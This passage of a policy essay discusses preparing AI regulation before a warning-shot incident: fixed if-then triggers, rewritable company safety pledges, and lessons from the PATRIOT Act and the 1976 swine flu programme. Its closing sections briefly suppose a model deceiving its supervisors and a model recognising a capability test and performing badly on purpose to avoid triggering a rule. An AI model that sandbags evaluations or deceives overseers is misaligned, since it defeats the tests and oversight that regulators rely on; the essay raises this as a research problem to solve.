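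| Investigation body | A reported incident | Nobody | Yes, if the company must report and cooperate |
| Crisis exercise | A date in the calendar | Nobody | No, but it trains the people who would |
| If-then rule | A test result or other stated condition | Nobody, if the rule is binding | Yes, if somebody independent does the measuring |
| Government capacity | A budget decision | Nobody | It helps officials understand a report |

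A rule with a trigger fixed in advance avoids the most uncertain step between an event and a policy response, which is whether people will see the event as a warning, because they have already agreed on what it means. Passing the rule still takes political will, but before the event, when opponents may be less worried about its cost and supporters have no victims to point to. California passed such a rule in SB 53, but the Hugging Face attack fell below its trigger.

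### Promises that companies can rewrite

Frontier developers have applied if-then commitments to themselves since 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Anthropic has carried out such a commitment when the burden was moderate. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters against weapons-related questions, because it could not rule out through testing that the model needed them. There had been no accident, and few people outside the industry were paying attention.

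Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

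This reasoning is hard to dismiss, because the race models support a similar conclusion about a company that expects its rivals to carry on. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it considered too dangerous for general release. A company is most likely to reconsider a voluntary commitment as the condition for acting on it gets closer, and the timing illustrates this weakness, although it doesn't prove that one event led to the other.

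Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has had a similar escape clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law could remove this excuse when the competitor is in the same country, but covering foreign competitors would require a treaty. Companies would also be unable to change a legal trigger on their own, although they could still lobby to change it.

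### The USA PATRIOT Act and other bad laws

The obvious danger of preparing for a policy window is that a bad law can pass during it as easily as a good one. In early October 2001, the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a fairly restrained surveillance bill. House leaders replaced it with a text closer to what the administration wanted. The final version of the USA PATRIOT Act passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, although many members had not had time to read it.

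Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, the National Security Agency relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013 from a leak. A federal privacy board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection that year, almost 14 years after passing the Act.

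The Act did some good by making it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, a change the official commission on the attacks later supported. Congress had also set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, which guaranteed another debate. But people who use a power get used to having it, and after a brief extension Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent.

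An AI emergency law could go wrong in similar ways. A Secretary of Commerce might use a shutdown order to punish a company that had annoyed the administration. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 after questioning how the military used its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's time limits and hearings reduce this danger, but a 45-day suspension that no ordinary lawsuit can stop would badly damage a company competing with fast-moving rivals.

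Supporters of preparation reply that haste is the reason to write the law early. Critics then have time to find mistakes, such as those in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The bill repeatedly cites its definitions by letter, but they are numbered, though a court could probably work out what Congress meant. A more serious problem is that officials may raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Early drafting doesn't guarantee a fair law, however, as the older proposals in the PATRIOT Act show.

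### False alarms and hoping for harm

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu that seemed related to the deadly strain of 1918. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the programme in December after some of the roughly 45 million people vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and agreed what evidence would justify using it.

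People who have a policy ready are tempted to treat every incident as the event they were waiting for. Suppose campaigners raise the alarm about 90% of the incidents that reveal a serious danger and 30% of those that don't. An alarm is then three times as likely when the danger is serious, so a legislator should take notice. If the second figure rises to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and she learns almost nothing from an alarm. Campaigners can protect their credibility by publishing their criteria beforehand and saying so when an incident doesn't meet them.

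A strategy that depends on accidents also gives its supporters a reason to welcome them. Holly Elmore criticizes the attitude of people who hope for warning shots, but that attitude could also lead them to act badly. A supporter might oppose a modest safety measure because it would prevent a useful small accident, or delay reporting a flaw until its consequences were more dramatic. People can prepare policies without doing either. The temptation is weakest when a harmless event, such as a test result, triggers the plan, and when its supporters promise to disclose every dangerous flaw they find as soon as they safely can.

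### Research still to be done

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* advises choosing a response in advance, but different kinds of event need different responses. If somebody steals a model's weights, officials may need to protect other companies' weights within hours. They would instead need access to a developer's records if there were evidence that its model had deceived its supervisors. A single bill written for "an AI incident" might suit neither case.

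Historians and political scientists could study policy windows that closed without a new law, which existing research tends to miss. Researchers could also survey the same officials before and after incidents to see whether agreeing on criteria in advance changes how they respond. Crisis exercises could test whether officials recognise the importance of a short confidential report like the one OpenAI might have sent in early July.

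The hardest research concerns the triggers. A law that restricts a model once it reaches a certain ability needs a test that companies can't easily game and courts will accept. A model that recognises the test might perform badly on purpose and never set off the rule. Before legislators choose the test, researchers who want if-then rules to replace public alarm as the trigger for regulation need a reliable way to detect this.
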